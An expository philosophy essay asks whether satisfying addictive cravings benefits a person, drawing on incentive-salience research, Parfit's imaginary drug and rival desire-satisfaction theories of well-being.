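In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) changed rats' bodily state without changing what they had learned. (Mike Robinson is not the Terry Robinson who proposed incentive-sensitization theory with Berridge.) They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever, together with a sound, signaled that a salt solution about three times saltier than seawater would flow into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned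 away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, without salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day, although it had only ever brought them a disgusting taste. They treated the other two levers as before. Once their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, before they had tasted the strong salt again.

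Multiplying a negative learned value by a positive κ can change its size but can't make it positive. For cases like this one, Zhang and colleagues instead add the logarithm of κ to the learned value. In their simulations, an unpleasant cue has a learned value of about −1.3. With natural logarithms, raising κ to 3 brings it to −0.2, so the cue still repels, while raising κ to 5 brings it to +0.3 and the cue attracts. They choose between multiplying and adding according to whether a reward changes from bad to good or only from weak to strong. This lets the model describe both kinds of case, but makes it a weaker test of the theory than a formula fixed in advance would be.

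The salt experiment is strong evidence against the view that a cue attracts an animal only because of the rewards that have followed it. It is weaker evidence that animals can "want" something without expecting any good from it, because the salt had become both pleasant to the rats and useful to their bodies. They "liked" it when they later tasted it in their sodium-hungry state, and most had already made "liking" faces at the lever. A critic might say that the rats had worked out from their new state that salt would now be good.

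Mike Robinson and Berridge reply that rats are usually bad at working this out. In earlier experiments, sodium-hungry rats often failed to perform actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while sodium-hungry. The researchers accept that their own rats must have remembered that the lever predicted saltiness, but these rats had no memory of saltiness being good. The critic can still call the brain's rapid revaluation of the remembered saltiness a prediction, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

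In *Separating desire from prediction of outcome value*, Berridge (2023) makes the broader claim that incentive salience can create desires even for outcomes that one remembers and predicts to be bad. He argues against researchers who define desire as nothing more than a prediction of gain. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines motivation as a state of acting to get an anticipated reward or avoid a punishment, which is much closer to the definition Berridge rejects. The rats that kept returning to the shock rod are better evidence for Berridge than the salt rats, because the rod never became pleasant, though the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shock.

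### Taking the drug to feel less bad

Many people with addictions say they take drugs to stop feeling terrible. Opponent-process theory explains how this could happen. A drug first produces a pleasant response, and the brain then produces an unpleasant one that brings mood back toward normal. With repeated use, the unpleasant response grows stronger and lasts longer, while the pleasant one stays the same. The drug therefore gives less pleasure overall, and the person feels worse when it wears off.

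Since the 1990s, the neuroscientist George Koob and colleagues have developed this idea into a theory of how addiction works in the brain. They attribute the unpleasant response largely to corticotropin-releasing factor, or CRF, a chemical the brain releases under stress. In their view, the main motive in addiction is to avoid withdrawal and other distress, including low moods that continue after the physical symptoms have gone.

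Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief but doubt that distress is the primary problem in addiction. If it were, relieving the distress should end the addiction. They cite a study of cocaine users that found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days without the drug. They also question whether corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) always signals distress. The amygdala releases it in response to food as well as stress, and when researchers stimulate CRF systems in rats, the rats work harder for rewards and even seek out the stimulation. This may help explain reports that happy events, such as a promotion or a lottery win, can lead to relapse.

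Some supporters of opponent-process theory reply that sensitization matters early in addiction but may not be a key mechanism later, when distress takes over. Robinson and Berridge hold nearly the opposite view, because sensitization outlasts withdrawal. The two sides still agree on a good deal. *The dark side of emotion* (2015), from the opponent-process side, accepts that drugs profoundly affect the cues that accompany them.

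The psychologist Lee Hogarth gives distress a different role. Hogarth argues that addicted people choose drugs deliberately because feeling bad makes the drug worth more to them, and criticizes theories on which they take drugs compulsively or by habit. This account fits the planning that Levy describes, and it doesn't require physical withdrawal. But feeling bad can't explain all drug use. *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value* (2022) cites work by Hogarth and Henry Chase, among others, in which pictures of cigarettes led smokers to smoke more even after they had smoked as much as they wanted.

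A desire for relief can be difficult to tell from amplified "wanting", because withdrawal may cause both. Robinson and Berridge cite evidence that opioid withdrawal makes people miserable and also makes drug cues more attractive. Offering relief by some other means could separate the two. Someone who wants the drug only for relief should lose interest in it once they feel better, whereas someone whose "wanting" has grown might still crave it whenever they see a cue.

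If relief is all the person wants, the drug is only a means to it, and the argument from addiction doesn't apply.

### Taking the drug without thinking

Habit theories explain drug use without referring to how good the drug is or how bad the person feels. In the oldest version, a habit is an automatic response to a cue, and it appears mainly when the person's attention is elsewhere. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Lighting a cigarette had become so closely tied to finishing food that he did it without deciding to.

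Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and other neuroscientists have developed a newer version that distinguishes actions that depend on the present value of a goal from actions that continue after the goal has lost its value. If a rat has eaten its fill of a food and still presses a lever for it, they call the pressing a habit. They think drug use becomes more habitual as addiction develops, and that control of it shifts to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learned sequences of movement. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* presents a 2016 study that supports this in people. Those addicted to cocaine behaved more habitually and were less able to adjust their behavior when circumstances changed.

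Robinson and Berridge object that an animal may keep pressing for reasons other than habit, including strong "wanting" that doesn't depend on how good the reward now is. The change in brain activity is ambiguous too, because rats and mice will work for stimulation of the dorsolateral striatum, and people addicted to cocaine crave it more when cues release more dopamine there. People also often have to solve new problems every day to get drugs, which an automatic routine can't do.

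Habit theorists have a harder time explaining why addiction feels compulsive, since Guthrie's cigarette didn't. Everitt and colleagues suggested that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. If this means that the person intensely wants to act, the theory comes close to incentive sensitization. Robbins resists that conclusion and compares the urge to a tic in Tourette's syndrome, which probably isn't motivated in the usual sense. On this view, the feeling that one must take the drug may be a rationalization of something one is already doing. Other habit theorists suggest that people act to relieve the distress of not performing the habit.

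Robinson and Berridge doubt that people experience drug-seeking as a tic, but they accept that an addicted person's urge may partly be to perform the familiar actions. Someone could "want" to light and smoke a cigarette as well as "want" the nicotine. Giving them nicotine another way would then leave part of the craving unsatisfied.

### Combining the accounts

These theories don't have to compete. Gibson argues that prediction error and incentive sensitization complement each other, because sensitization can amplify "wanting" for a drug only after the person has learned to want it to some degree. Gibson also asks why sensitization doesn't strengthen a person's response to every reward cue equally. Zhang and colleagues answer that κ differs between appetites, so a drug user can have a high κ for drugs and an ordinary one for food, though the effect sometimes spills over into other appetites,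 as in compulsive sexuality. But this answer largely assumes the focus on drugs rather than explaining it. Distorted learning about drugs in particular might explain that focus.

The table describes each mechanism as if it acted alone, but several can act together, which makes the philosophical question harder to settle for any one person. Someone may start drinking in the evening to calm down, overestimate how good the next drink will be, and order another because the bottle is in view. Part of that craving has an ordinary purpose, relief, but the part that comes from amplified "wanting" may still go beyond any good the person expects.

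| Account | Why the person pursues the drug | What this implies for the argument from addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The brain has learned too high a value for the drug | If this produces a false belief, the person may want a good that the drug does not provide |
| Opponent process | The person feels bad without it | The drug brings real relief, and the person wants it as a means |
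| Habit | A cue sets off a routine | There may be no strong desire to satisfy |
| Incentive salience | A cue attracts them beyond what they expect from the drug | The want may rest on no expected good, so the argument applies if "wanting" counts as desire |

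## What does Parfit's imaginary drug show?

Unlike real drugs, Derek Parfit's imaginary one gives its users a strong craving and almost nothing else.

Parfit tells a reader who accepts a summative theory that he is about to make their life go better by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its aftereffects are neither pleasant nor painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if the reader doesn't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit gives them ample supplies of the drug, so they always can. They will spend the rest of each day as they do now.

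Parfit supposes that the reader would not welcome this offer and would always regret being addicted if he injected them anyway. But this reluctance and regret would probably be weaker than the morning desires, because little is at stake. The reader might dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and carrying the drug around would be a minor nuisance.

### The sum

Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and the standing wish to be cured has a strength of 3. Every day the person satisfies the craving and fails to get the cure, so the drug adds 10 − 3 = 7 to the day's total. The drug changes nothing else about the day. After a year, they are 7 × 365 = 2,555 units better off. If the theory counts the wish to be cured only once, the figure is 3,650 − 3 = 3,647.

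Either way, the summative theory implies that Parfit has benefited this person by making them addicted. It also implies that a stronger drug would have benefited them more, since a craving of strength 20 would add 17 a day. Parfit finds this implausible. He thinks that having and satisfying these desires is in no way better for someone, and that one needn't be a hedonist to agree.

### What Parfit gains by removing pleasure, pain and harm

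Parfit leaves pleasure, relief and harm out of his example, so a summative theorist cannot give the replies available for a real drug. The only possible benefit left is the satisfaction of the desire.

The threat of pain still complicates the case. Someone who knows that going without the drug will become painful after an hour has a good reason to inject, and may want the injection partly to avoid that pain. The example works only if they also want the injection for its own sake. Because of this threat, almost any theory of well-being can imply that an addicted person is better off taking the morning dose. The theories differ on whether being addicted and taking the drug every day is better for the person than never having had it.

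Real addiction is in one way easier for a summative theory to handle than Parfit's imaginary drug. Satisfying a craving of strength 10 may lead someone to lose their job, savings and marriage, and if the desires this frustrates have a combined strength of 15, the theory implies that the person is worse off. Parfit's drug causes no such losses. Heathwood points out that its users don't need ever larger doses, fall ill, give up other things or worry about running out, and that by ordinary medical standards they aren't addicted. Heathwood thinks the word "addict" makes readers assume that something bad is happening.

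This is a fair warning, but the argument doesn't depend on the word. If we described the same person as having a daily urge to inject a harmless liquid that does nothing for them, it would still be hard to see how they had gained. The closest real case would be someone who intensely "wants" a drug they don't like at all, if such people exist.

A more serious objection is that the case may be impossible. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows they are getting it, and still wants it as they get it, yet feels no pleasure. Parfit himself adopts the view, in the same text, that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injection would have to be pleasant. In that case, Heathwood argues, Parfit has done nothing worse than a friend who introduces someone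 to a healthy food that they come to crave every day and can always get.

This shows a tension in what Parfit wrote in 1984, but not that the case is impossible. Heathwood notes that Parfit later preferred a view on which pleasure depends on liking an experience. On that view, someone could want the injection throughout and still not enjoy it. Experiments that separate "wanting" from liking make this easier to believe, although most of them measure how hard an animal pursues something it doesn't yet have. The craving might stop as the needle went in. Some desire theorists could then deny that the injection is a benefit, because they think getting what you want benefits you only if you still want it when you get it.

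### Counting only global preferences

Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but rejects this because it would also exclude the desire to be free of pain. He instead counts only global preferences, which here are the reader's preferences not to become addicted and, once addicted, to be cured. This excludes the morning cravings, so all the 10s are left out of the sum and only the frustrated wish of strength 3 remains. On this theory, the drug has therefore made the reader's life worse.

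Parfit leaves out the cravings because the person has already taken them into account. The person knows that they will have a strong desire every morning and will always be able to satisfy it, and they would still rather not live like that.

He supports this solution with a second case. Someone can have either fifty wonderful years, full of happiness, love and achievement, or an endless series of years that are barely worth living, with nothing bad in them and a few small pleasures each day. If each wonderful year is worth 1,000 units and each dull year is worth 1, the dull life has the larger total once it lasts more than 50,000 years. Parfit doesn't believe this would make it the better life. A global theory is consistent with his view if the person would prefer the fifty years whichever life they led.

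In a later version, Parfit contrasted a hundred wonderful years with an eternity of muzak and potatoes. Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, defends choosing the shorter life with James Griffin's idea that someone who prefers one whole way of living to another has already weighed what each contains, so there is nothing left to add up. Rendall also cites a difficulty raised by Noah Lemos, who would rather have thirty more years of muzak and potatoes than one more minute of ecstasy. So quality doesn't always seem to outweigh quantity, even when people compare whole stretches of life.

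Heathwood makes two replies on behalf of summative theories. One is that a person who spends the dull life wishing for the other life has a frustrated desire every day, which lowers the total on a summative theory. If the small pleasures add 1 unit a year and the frustrated wish subtracts 2, the dull life's total falls every year and never reaches the other life's. Parfit's objection therefore works only if the person in the dull life has no such wish, or only a very weak one.

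The other reply accepts that the dull life is better. A hundred years, each 95% as good as one of the fifty wonderful years, seem clearly better than those fifty. Two hundred years, each 95% as good as one of those hundred, seem better still. After 90 such steps, each year is only about 1% as good as the first ones, but every life in the series seems better than the one before. If "better than" carries over from step to step, the last life is better than the first. Heathwood cites J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted a similar conclusion in 1927 and suggested that people resist it because they can't properly imagine such enormous lengths of time.

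Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't help much with the drug case. Each day of the dull life does the person a little good, and the dispute is over whether enough of these days can outweigh fifty wonderful years. But a single morning injection doesn't seem to do the person any good. Someone could therefore accept that the long, dull life is better and still refuse to count the injections as a benefit.

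### Does a global theory ignore too much of daily life?

A global theory gives no weight to the morning craving, but only because it gives no weight to any particular desire. A thirsty walker's desire for water and a patient's desire for a toothache to stop don't count either. Parfit can reply that these desires count indirectly, because someone comparing two lives that differ only in toothaches would prefer the one with fewer. This is a good reply for people who can make the comparison. But few people ever think about their toothaches in this way, so the theory has to rely on what they would prefer if they did.

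Many creatures can't make the comparison. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, discusses Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's objection that a global theory can't explain what is good for beings unable to picture their lives over long periods. Plant thinks they understate the problem. A dog set on fire is in agony but has no view of its life as a whole, so a global theory implies that nothing can be good or bad for it. The same would be true of the rats that kept returning to the shock rod.

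One could adopt a global theory for people and another theory for animals. Plant replies that some parent and child among our ancestors would then have had almost identical minds, even though their good consisted in entirely different things. It would also be odd if the desire to escape pain mattered in itself for an animal but not for a creature that could think about its whole life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder kind of global theory, which gives preferences about one's life as a whole some priority over other desires. This lets the toothache count, but it makes the drug a harder case, because a strong enough craving can outweigh the wish to be cured whatever fixed weight the theory gives to global preferences. For the wish to outweigh the craving, each unit of the wish would have to count for more than 3.3 units of craving, or more than 10 if the craving had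 a strength of 30.

It is also unclear which preferences are global. Heathwood observes that Parfit's early hope of becoming a philosopher wasn't about his whole life, though few desires seem bigger. Parfit's definition includes preferences about a part of one's life considered as a whole, which would cover a career. But this morning's injection is also a part of the person's life, and if they consider it as a whole when they want it, their craving counts as a global preference too.

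Even if Parfit could fix the definition, Heathwood doesn't see why a weak wish about one's life should defeat a much stronger desire that returns every day. He compares the person on the drug to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with a wish not to have certain innocent pleasures. It would be best for them to lose the wish. If they can't, Heathwood thinks they should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the weaker frustration. The comparison is persuasive because the pleasures are plainly worth having. If Parfit's drug gives no pleasure, its user has nothing comparable to enjoy, and the wish to be rid of it seems reasonable.

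### Can the drug change the preference?

Parfit's solution depends on the addicted person still preferring to be free of the drug. He simply supposes that they would, but a drug that can create a craving might also change someone's view of their life.

Parfit's own method for dealing with changing preferences can favor addiction, which is awkward for him. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. If he goes to the party, he will be mildly glad he did, and if he stays home, he will be very glad. He concludes that staying home gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, the addicted life would be better if people who turn down the drug are mildly glad they did, while the drug makes those who take it very glad to be addicted.

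Trouble can arise even when the preference for being drug-free survives. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives a small numerical model in which positive numbers mean that a person favors a life, negative numbers mean that they disfavor it, and zero means that they are neutral. One of Bykvist's examples can be applied to the drug:

| | Attitude to the drug-free life | Attitude to the addicted life |
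|---|---|---|
| While drug-free | 0 | −2 |
| While addicted | 8 | 6 |

This person prefers the drug-free life by two points whether or not they are addicted, so on Parfit's view it is better for them. But they are neutral about the drug-free life while leading it, and they favor the addicted life while leading that. If a life is good for someone when they favor it as they live it, only the addicted life is good for them. The two ideas can't both be right, although each seems a natural part of a desire theory. Bykvist gives up the idea that a person's preference between two lives settles which is better, and holds that this depends on how they feel about each life while leading it.

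The example is compatible with Parfit's verdict on his own drug, because that drug leaves the rest of the person's life as it was and gives them no reason to see it more favorably. But the example is a problem for anyone who uses a global theory to deal with addiction in general, because other drugs might well affect how people see their lives.

*The Desire Machine* describes the extreme case, in which a minor brain operation makes people want everything that actually happens. They then approve of their lives completely and lose any motivation to change them. Judged by their new preferences, the operation was a great success. Judging by their earlier preferences instead would make nearly every change of desire look like a mistake, including the changes that come with growing up. The paper proposes giving a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its object is. This might deal with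 the injections too, but it relies on a standard for what is worth wanting that goes beyond what the person wants.

### The trolley variation

The drug case gives desire theorists a reason to count only global preferences, but Heathwood uses another case to show the danger of doing so. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill only you. You decide that each of the five matters as much as you do, and pull the lever.

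You did what you most wanted to do, all things considered. If the best outcome for a person is the one they most prefer, you acted in your own interest by getting yourself killed. This seems absurd, since you gave up your own good for the sake of others.

A desire theorist can avoid this result by also counting the desires you would have had later. Suppose your wish to save the five has a strength of 50, and the rest of your life would have brought a net 2,000 units of satisfaction. Pulling the lever gains you 50 and loses you 2,000, so it is a great sacrifice. But adding up future satisfactions in this way, as summative theories do, also makes Parfit's drug a benefit, because the drug gives you a strong desire and satisfies it every morning for the rest of your life.

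If only global preferences count, the cravings the drug satisfies each morning add nothing to your well-being. But in the trolley case, the many particular satisfactions you would have had if you had lived don't count either. If you prefer a short life that ends in saving five people to a long one in which you let them die, the theory implies that the short life is better for you. Heathwood calls the two cases a Scylla and Charybdis, because avoiding one problem leads to the other. To avoid both, he proposes counting only desires for things that genuinely appeal to the person.

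A global theorist could reply that your preference was about the five workers, and that Parfit counts only preferences about one's own life. For your own life, you may have badly wanted to grow old. This reply works for many people who would pull the lever, but not for someone who also wants, for its own sake, to live and die as a person who makes such sacrifices. That is a preference about their life as a whole, and if it is strong enough, a global theory implies that being killed by the trolley was the best thing that could have happened to them.

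## Is creating a craving and meeting it different from helping someone who already has one?

In Parfit's offer, he first gives someone a craving and then makes sure they can satisfy it. A person who helps someone with an existing craving takes only the second step. Many people would judge these cases differently. Making someone crave a drug seems no favor, even if they get a lifetime's supply, but giving a harmless drug to someone who already craves it can seem kind.

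### Three comparisons

Whether the drug makes someone better off depends on what we compare their life with. We can compare a person who has the craving and a steady supply with:

- someone who never became addicted,
- someone who has the craving but can't get the drug, or
- someone who was addicted and is now cured.

Parfit asked whether we would benefit someone by addicting them to a drug and then supplying it. Premise 3 of the argument from addiction is that getting the drug is in itself no benefit to a person who wants it, so it is about someone who already has the craving. A person could agree with Parfit that creating the craving and meeting it is no favor, but still reject premise 3 because they think each injection does some good once the craving exists.

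This wouldn't save the simple desire theory, which adds up satisfactions however the desires arose. If an addict has a daily craving of strength 10 and a wish of strength 3 to be cured, they again gain 7 units a day when supplied with the drug. If they can't get it, both desires are frustrated and their total is −13, even ignoring any pain. For someone who never became addicted, or who is cured and no longer thinks about the drug, it contributes 0.

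The simple theory therefore implies that supplying an addicted person is better than refusing them, which is plausible if the drug is harmless. But it also implies that a doctor who cures an addicted person who has a secure supply lowers their well-being by 7 units a day.

### Satisfying desires and creating satisfied desires

In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) distinguishes two views. Proactive desire satisfactionism holds that a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that is then satisfied. Reactive desire satisfactionism holds that a person can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they already have, in some sense. Dietz takes the distinction from Brian Barry, who suggested in 1989 that a desire theorist could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Barry was answering John Rawls, who had objected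 that desire-based theories require people to abandon their attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promise more satisfaction.

The simple theory is proactive, but the reactive view seems to give more plausible answers in all three comparisons. Before the first injection, the person has no craving to satisfy and would rather not become addicted, so the offer does them no good. Once they crave the drug, giving it to them satisfies a desire they have. If a doctor offers a cure in the evening, after that day's craving has passed, the cure satisfies their existing wish to be free, while the next morning's craving doesn't exist yet.

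Other cases support the reactive view. Christoph Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. This does not seem to do Kate a favor. Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. Connie Rosati holds that what is good for a person must suit them, and that someone who comes to care about things through hypnosis or brain surgery has instead been made to suit those things.

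But new desires often seem to improve people's lives. Introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love seems to benefit them, even if they hadn't wanted a hobby before. Dietz adds that death can be a great loss to a newborn baby, a carefree teenager or a heartbroken lover, who may have no significant desires about the distant future. Much of what they would lose is the satisfaction of desires they don't have yet. And if giving someone a desire that will be frustrated harms them, it is natural to think that giving them one that will be satisfied benefits them.

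### Can a craving count in one comparison and not in another?

The reactive view is also hard to state as a theory of well-being. Dietz imagines a hypnotist who makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, she now seems to benefit from getting the book. A bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming but can't prevent it also seems to benefit her by ordering the book beforehand.

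Suppose a nurse learns that a stranger will inject a patient with Parfit's drug tonight, and arranges for a supply to arrive by morning. If satisfying cravings is good for people, the nurse has helped the patient. To deny that the stranger has helped too, we have to count the craving when we judge the nurse's action but not when we judge the stranger's, although both actions lead to the same satisfied craving in the same life.

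Dietz considers several ways to do this and finds serious problems with each. One is to exclude desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an injection. But then satisfying the patient's craving never counts, so the nurse hasn't helped by satisfying it. Another is to exclude all future desires, but then the nurse's order does no good when it is placed, and people gain nothing by saving money for things they will want only later.

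Dietz's most careful attempt makes benefit relative to whoever is judging it. A desire counts, from someone's point of view at a given time, only if its existence doesn't depend on what they do then. The nurse can count the patient's future craving, but tonight the stranger can't, because it depends on whether the stranger gives the injection. This is the right answer about both of them. But the patient doesn't control the injection either, so from the patient's point of view the craving counts and the injection is, strangely, a benefit. On this view, the stranger could also correctly call the injection a benefit the next day, when the craving no longer depends on anything they do. Dietz rejects the proposal partly for these reasons.

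Dale Dorsey explains the distinction with a theory of self-interested reasons, on which a person has such a reason only to promote things they want independently of the choice they are making. Someone who receives Parfit's offer therefore has no self-interested reason to accept it, even if the addicted life would contain more well-being. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) objects that people sometimes have reason to change what they want. Someone who prefers Japanese food, but would love Burmese food far more if they tried it, has some reason to try it. A man who longs to be taller has reason to lose that desire if he can.

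Yu keeps the simple theory and attributes our resistance to desires that descriptions of these cases leave out. In an example of Dorsey's, a pilot named Faith can either become an astronaut, as she has long wanted, or take a pill that replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire for the job she already has. Suppose each ambition has a strength of 5, and she also has a desire of strength 3 to keep the ambitions that are central to who she is. Becoming an astronaut gives her 5 + 3 = 8, while the pill gives her 5 − 3 = 2 because it frustrates her desire to keep those ambitions. So the simple theory can explain why she should refuse the pill.

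Most people don't want a drug to change their minds, which may well be part of why Parfit's offer is unappealing. But this explanation depends on how strong that desire is. Yu accepts that Faith should be indifferent if the pill also gave her a desire of strength 6 to lose her old ambition, since 5 − 3 + 6 is again 8. Parfit's drug creates a craving much stronger than any reluctance to have it, so hidden desires as weak as Faith's would not make the offer a bad one.

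### Unmet desires as debts

Another approach treats every unsatisfied desire as a debt. Satisfying the desire clears the debt but adds nothing further. For example, *empty universe* (2011) describes someone who tricks you into a burning desire for marshmallows and then feeds you plenty of them. The marshmallows only clear the debt that the trick created.

McMahan (2025) explains in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Peter Singer proposed this "debit view" for a reason unrelated to addiction. Singer had argued that killing a person is wrong largely because it frustrates their desire to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why creating a new person with an equally strong desire to live couldn't make up for this. Singer replied that creating and satisfying a new desire has no offsetting value. He pointed out that people don't make themselves thirsty just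 because there is plenty of water.

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends the same idea under the name antifrustrationism. He holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. The table compares this view with the simple theory, using the same strengths as before.

| Daily total | Never addicted | Addicted and supplied | Addicted and refused | Cured |
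|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 0 | 10 − 3 = 7 | −10 − 3 = −13 | 0 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | 0 − 3 = −3 | −10 − 3 = −13 | 0 |

Antifrustrationism gives the intuitive answer in all three comparisons. Becoming addicted makes the person slightly worse off, supplying the drug is much better for them than refusing it, and curing them is better still. It does this without excluding any desires or making benefit depend on who is judging.

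It also fits a view that Richard Holton defended in a lecture, as Pugh reports in *Addiction, Desire, and The Polluted Environment*. Holton compares companies that surround people with triggers for sugar cravings to companies that pollute the air, and argues that companies have an obligation not to trigger such cravings. If an unmet craving is a debt, a company that triggers one and then sells the sweet charges people to clear a debt it created. On the simple theory, the company benefits its customers unless the price, the damage to their health or some other frustration outweighs the satisfaction.

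The drawback is that antifrustrationism applies equally to every other desire. If someone falls in love, has children they adore and finishes the book they always wanted to write, satisfying these desires leaves them no better off than if they had never existed. If one small wish of strength 1 goes unmet, their life has a value of −1, which is worse than never existing. Fehige accepts this, but few others are likely to. McMahan objects that on the debit view, desires could give people only "ill-being and neutral-being", never well-being.

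Singer answers that lives also contain goods that don't depend on desire, such as pleasure, love and knowledge. With these goods, a life can be worth living, and a drug can count as a benefit when people enjoy it. But this answer gives up the claim that getting what one wants is the only thing good in itself. The good in a satisfying life comes from these other goods, and satisfying desires only prevents a loss.

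McMahan thinks the debit view is right about some desires. He uses Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if we are going to be alive anyway, and categorical desires, which give us a reason to go on living. Thirst is usually conditional, while wanting to see our children grow up is usually categorical. McMahan holds that satisfying purely conditional desires only prevents ill-being, whereas developing and satisfying categorical ones makes life better.

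This distinction offers a desire theorist a middle position, on which satisfying a craving only cancels the harm of having it, but satisfying desires tied to projects and attachments can make a person better off. Parfit's morning craving looks conditional, since it gives the person no reason to want another morning. But a craving could also be categorical, if a person were so attached to a drug that they wanted to stay alive to keep taking it. A theorist who held the middle position would have to count satisfying that craving as a benefit, even if the person got no pleasure from the drug.

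### Heathwood's defense of the satisfied craving

Heathwood uses the example of a polluted river to argue that satisfying a desire can be good in itself but bad overall. The same reasoning applies to a craving that deprives someone of other things they want.

Suppose a man craves a drink with a strength of 10. If he drinks tonight, he will miss his daughter's recital, lose a shift at work and break a promise to his wife. His desires to avoid these things have strengths of 6, 5 and 4, which add up to 15. If he drinks, his total is 10 − 15 = −5. If he doesn't, it is 15 − 10 = 5. The simple theory implies that he is 10 units better off staying sober.

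Now suppose that sensitization doubles the craving to 20, while the drink gives him no more pleasure than before and he cares just as much about his family and job. If he drinks, his total is 20 − 15 = 5, and if he doesn't, it is 15 − 20 = −5. The theory now implies that he is better off drinking, although only the strength of his craving has changed.

Heathwood can reply that a stronger craving is more miserable to resist. This may be true, but the reply then relies on the misery, which a hedonist could count too. If the craving is strong but not painful, the simple theory still gives the same result.

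Heathwood discusses a similar worry about desires that come from advertising. A late-night viewer sees an infomercial and badly wants a vacuum device for cutting hair. Often the desire will be gone by the time the device arrives. There is then no desire to satisfy, because the simple theory requires a person to still want a thing when they get it. But if the buyer is glad to have the device and stays satisfied with it, Heathwood thinks they are better off, and that it would be paternalistic to deny this because of how the desire arose. Someone might object that such a desire doesn't belong to the buyer's true self. He replies that this can only mean that it conflicts with many of the buyer's other desires, which the theory already counts when it adds up their well-being.

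This is a good defense of the happy customer. It is less convincing for a craving without pleasure, because we naturally imagine the customer enjoying the device, and that enjoyment may make the benefit plausible. Heathwood's paper leaves Parfit's drug aside.

His remarks on taste also show how strongly the simple theory favors new desires. He suggests that someone who learns to love Mozart may be better off than someone content with piped music, because the desire for Mozart can become more intense, and satisfying a more intense desire brings a greater benefit. By the same reasoning, someone with an unlimited supply of a drug would be best off with the strongest craving they can get.

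### The liberal account of addiction

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend people's drug use in a different way. Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, set out the three claims of what Foddy and Savulescu call the liberal view: that we don't know whether an addicted person values anything more than satisfying their addictive desires, that we don't know whether they act autonomously when they take drugs, and that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites.

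Foddy and Savulescu think others reject these claims mainly out of prejudice about how people should live. Sugar, sex and gambling also change the brain's reward system, yet people don't call a taste for sugar a brain disease. Much of the harm drug users suffer comes from stigma and the law. Users who say they hate the drug and can't help taking it may say so because it is the only explanation for which other people will forgive them.

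The first claim is a useful warning against assuming that addicted people "really" value their health and families more than the drug, and so concluding that the drug can't be good for them. *Addiction and autonomy* supports the warning by arguing that people who rely on a drug to cope with everyday life may come to see it as part of a good life, and that there seems to be no way to tell whether the values they held before addiction are more central to them.

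But even if someone values nothing above a drug, it doesn't follow that getting it is good for them, unless one already accepts something like a desire theory. The same is true of the claim about autonomy, because a person can autonomously choose something that does them no good. Nordenfelt's *On Concepts and Theories of Addiction* explains that Foddy and Savulescu ask only whether a person can process information and choose in line with their own preferences, not whether those preferences are reasonable. So the liberal view removes some reasons for denying that the drug is a benefit, without showing that it is one.

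Foddy and Savulescu also describe addictions as "strong appetites toward pleasure", so cravings that give no pleasure are a problem for the third claim. Kennett and colleagues tested this description by interviewing 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. Some said pleasure had always been their main reason for using. Others said it had been their reason at first, but the pleasure had faded. A third group said they had never really got pleasure from using. People in the last two groups were somewhat puzzled by their own continued use.

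Foddy and Savulescu distrust reports like these because taking drugs for pleasure is stigmatized. The psychiatrist Theodore Dalrymple noticed that patients described their addiction to him as suffering but talked about pleasure with one another in the hallway. Kennett and colleagues reply that people may be ambivalent and express different sides of their ambivalence to different listeners. Friends who use drugs can also pressure people to keep using, and one interviewee noticed that everyone offered her a shot once she had been clean for six months. The interviewees also talked freely about pleasure. One called his two years on heroin among the best of his life, though he gave it up because of its consequences for him. So stigma doesn't seem to have stopped people from admitting enjoyment, although people can still be wrong about their own motives.

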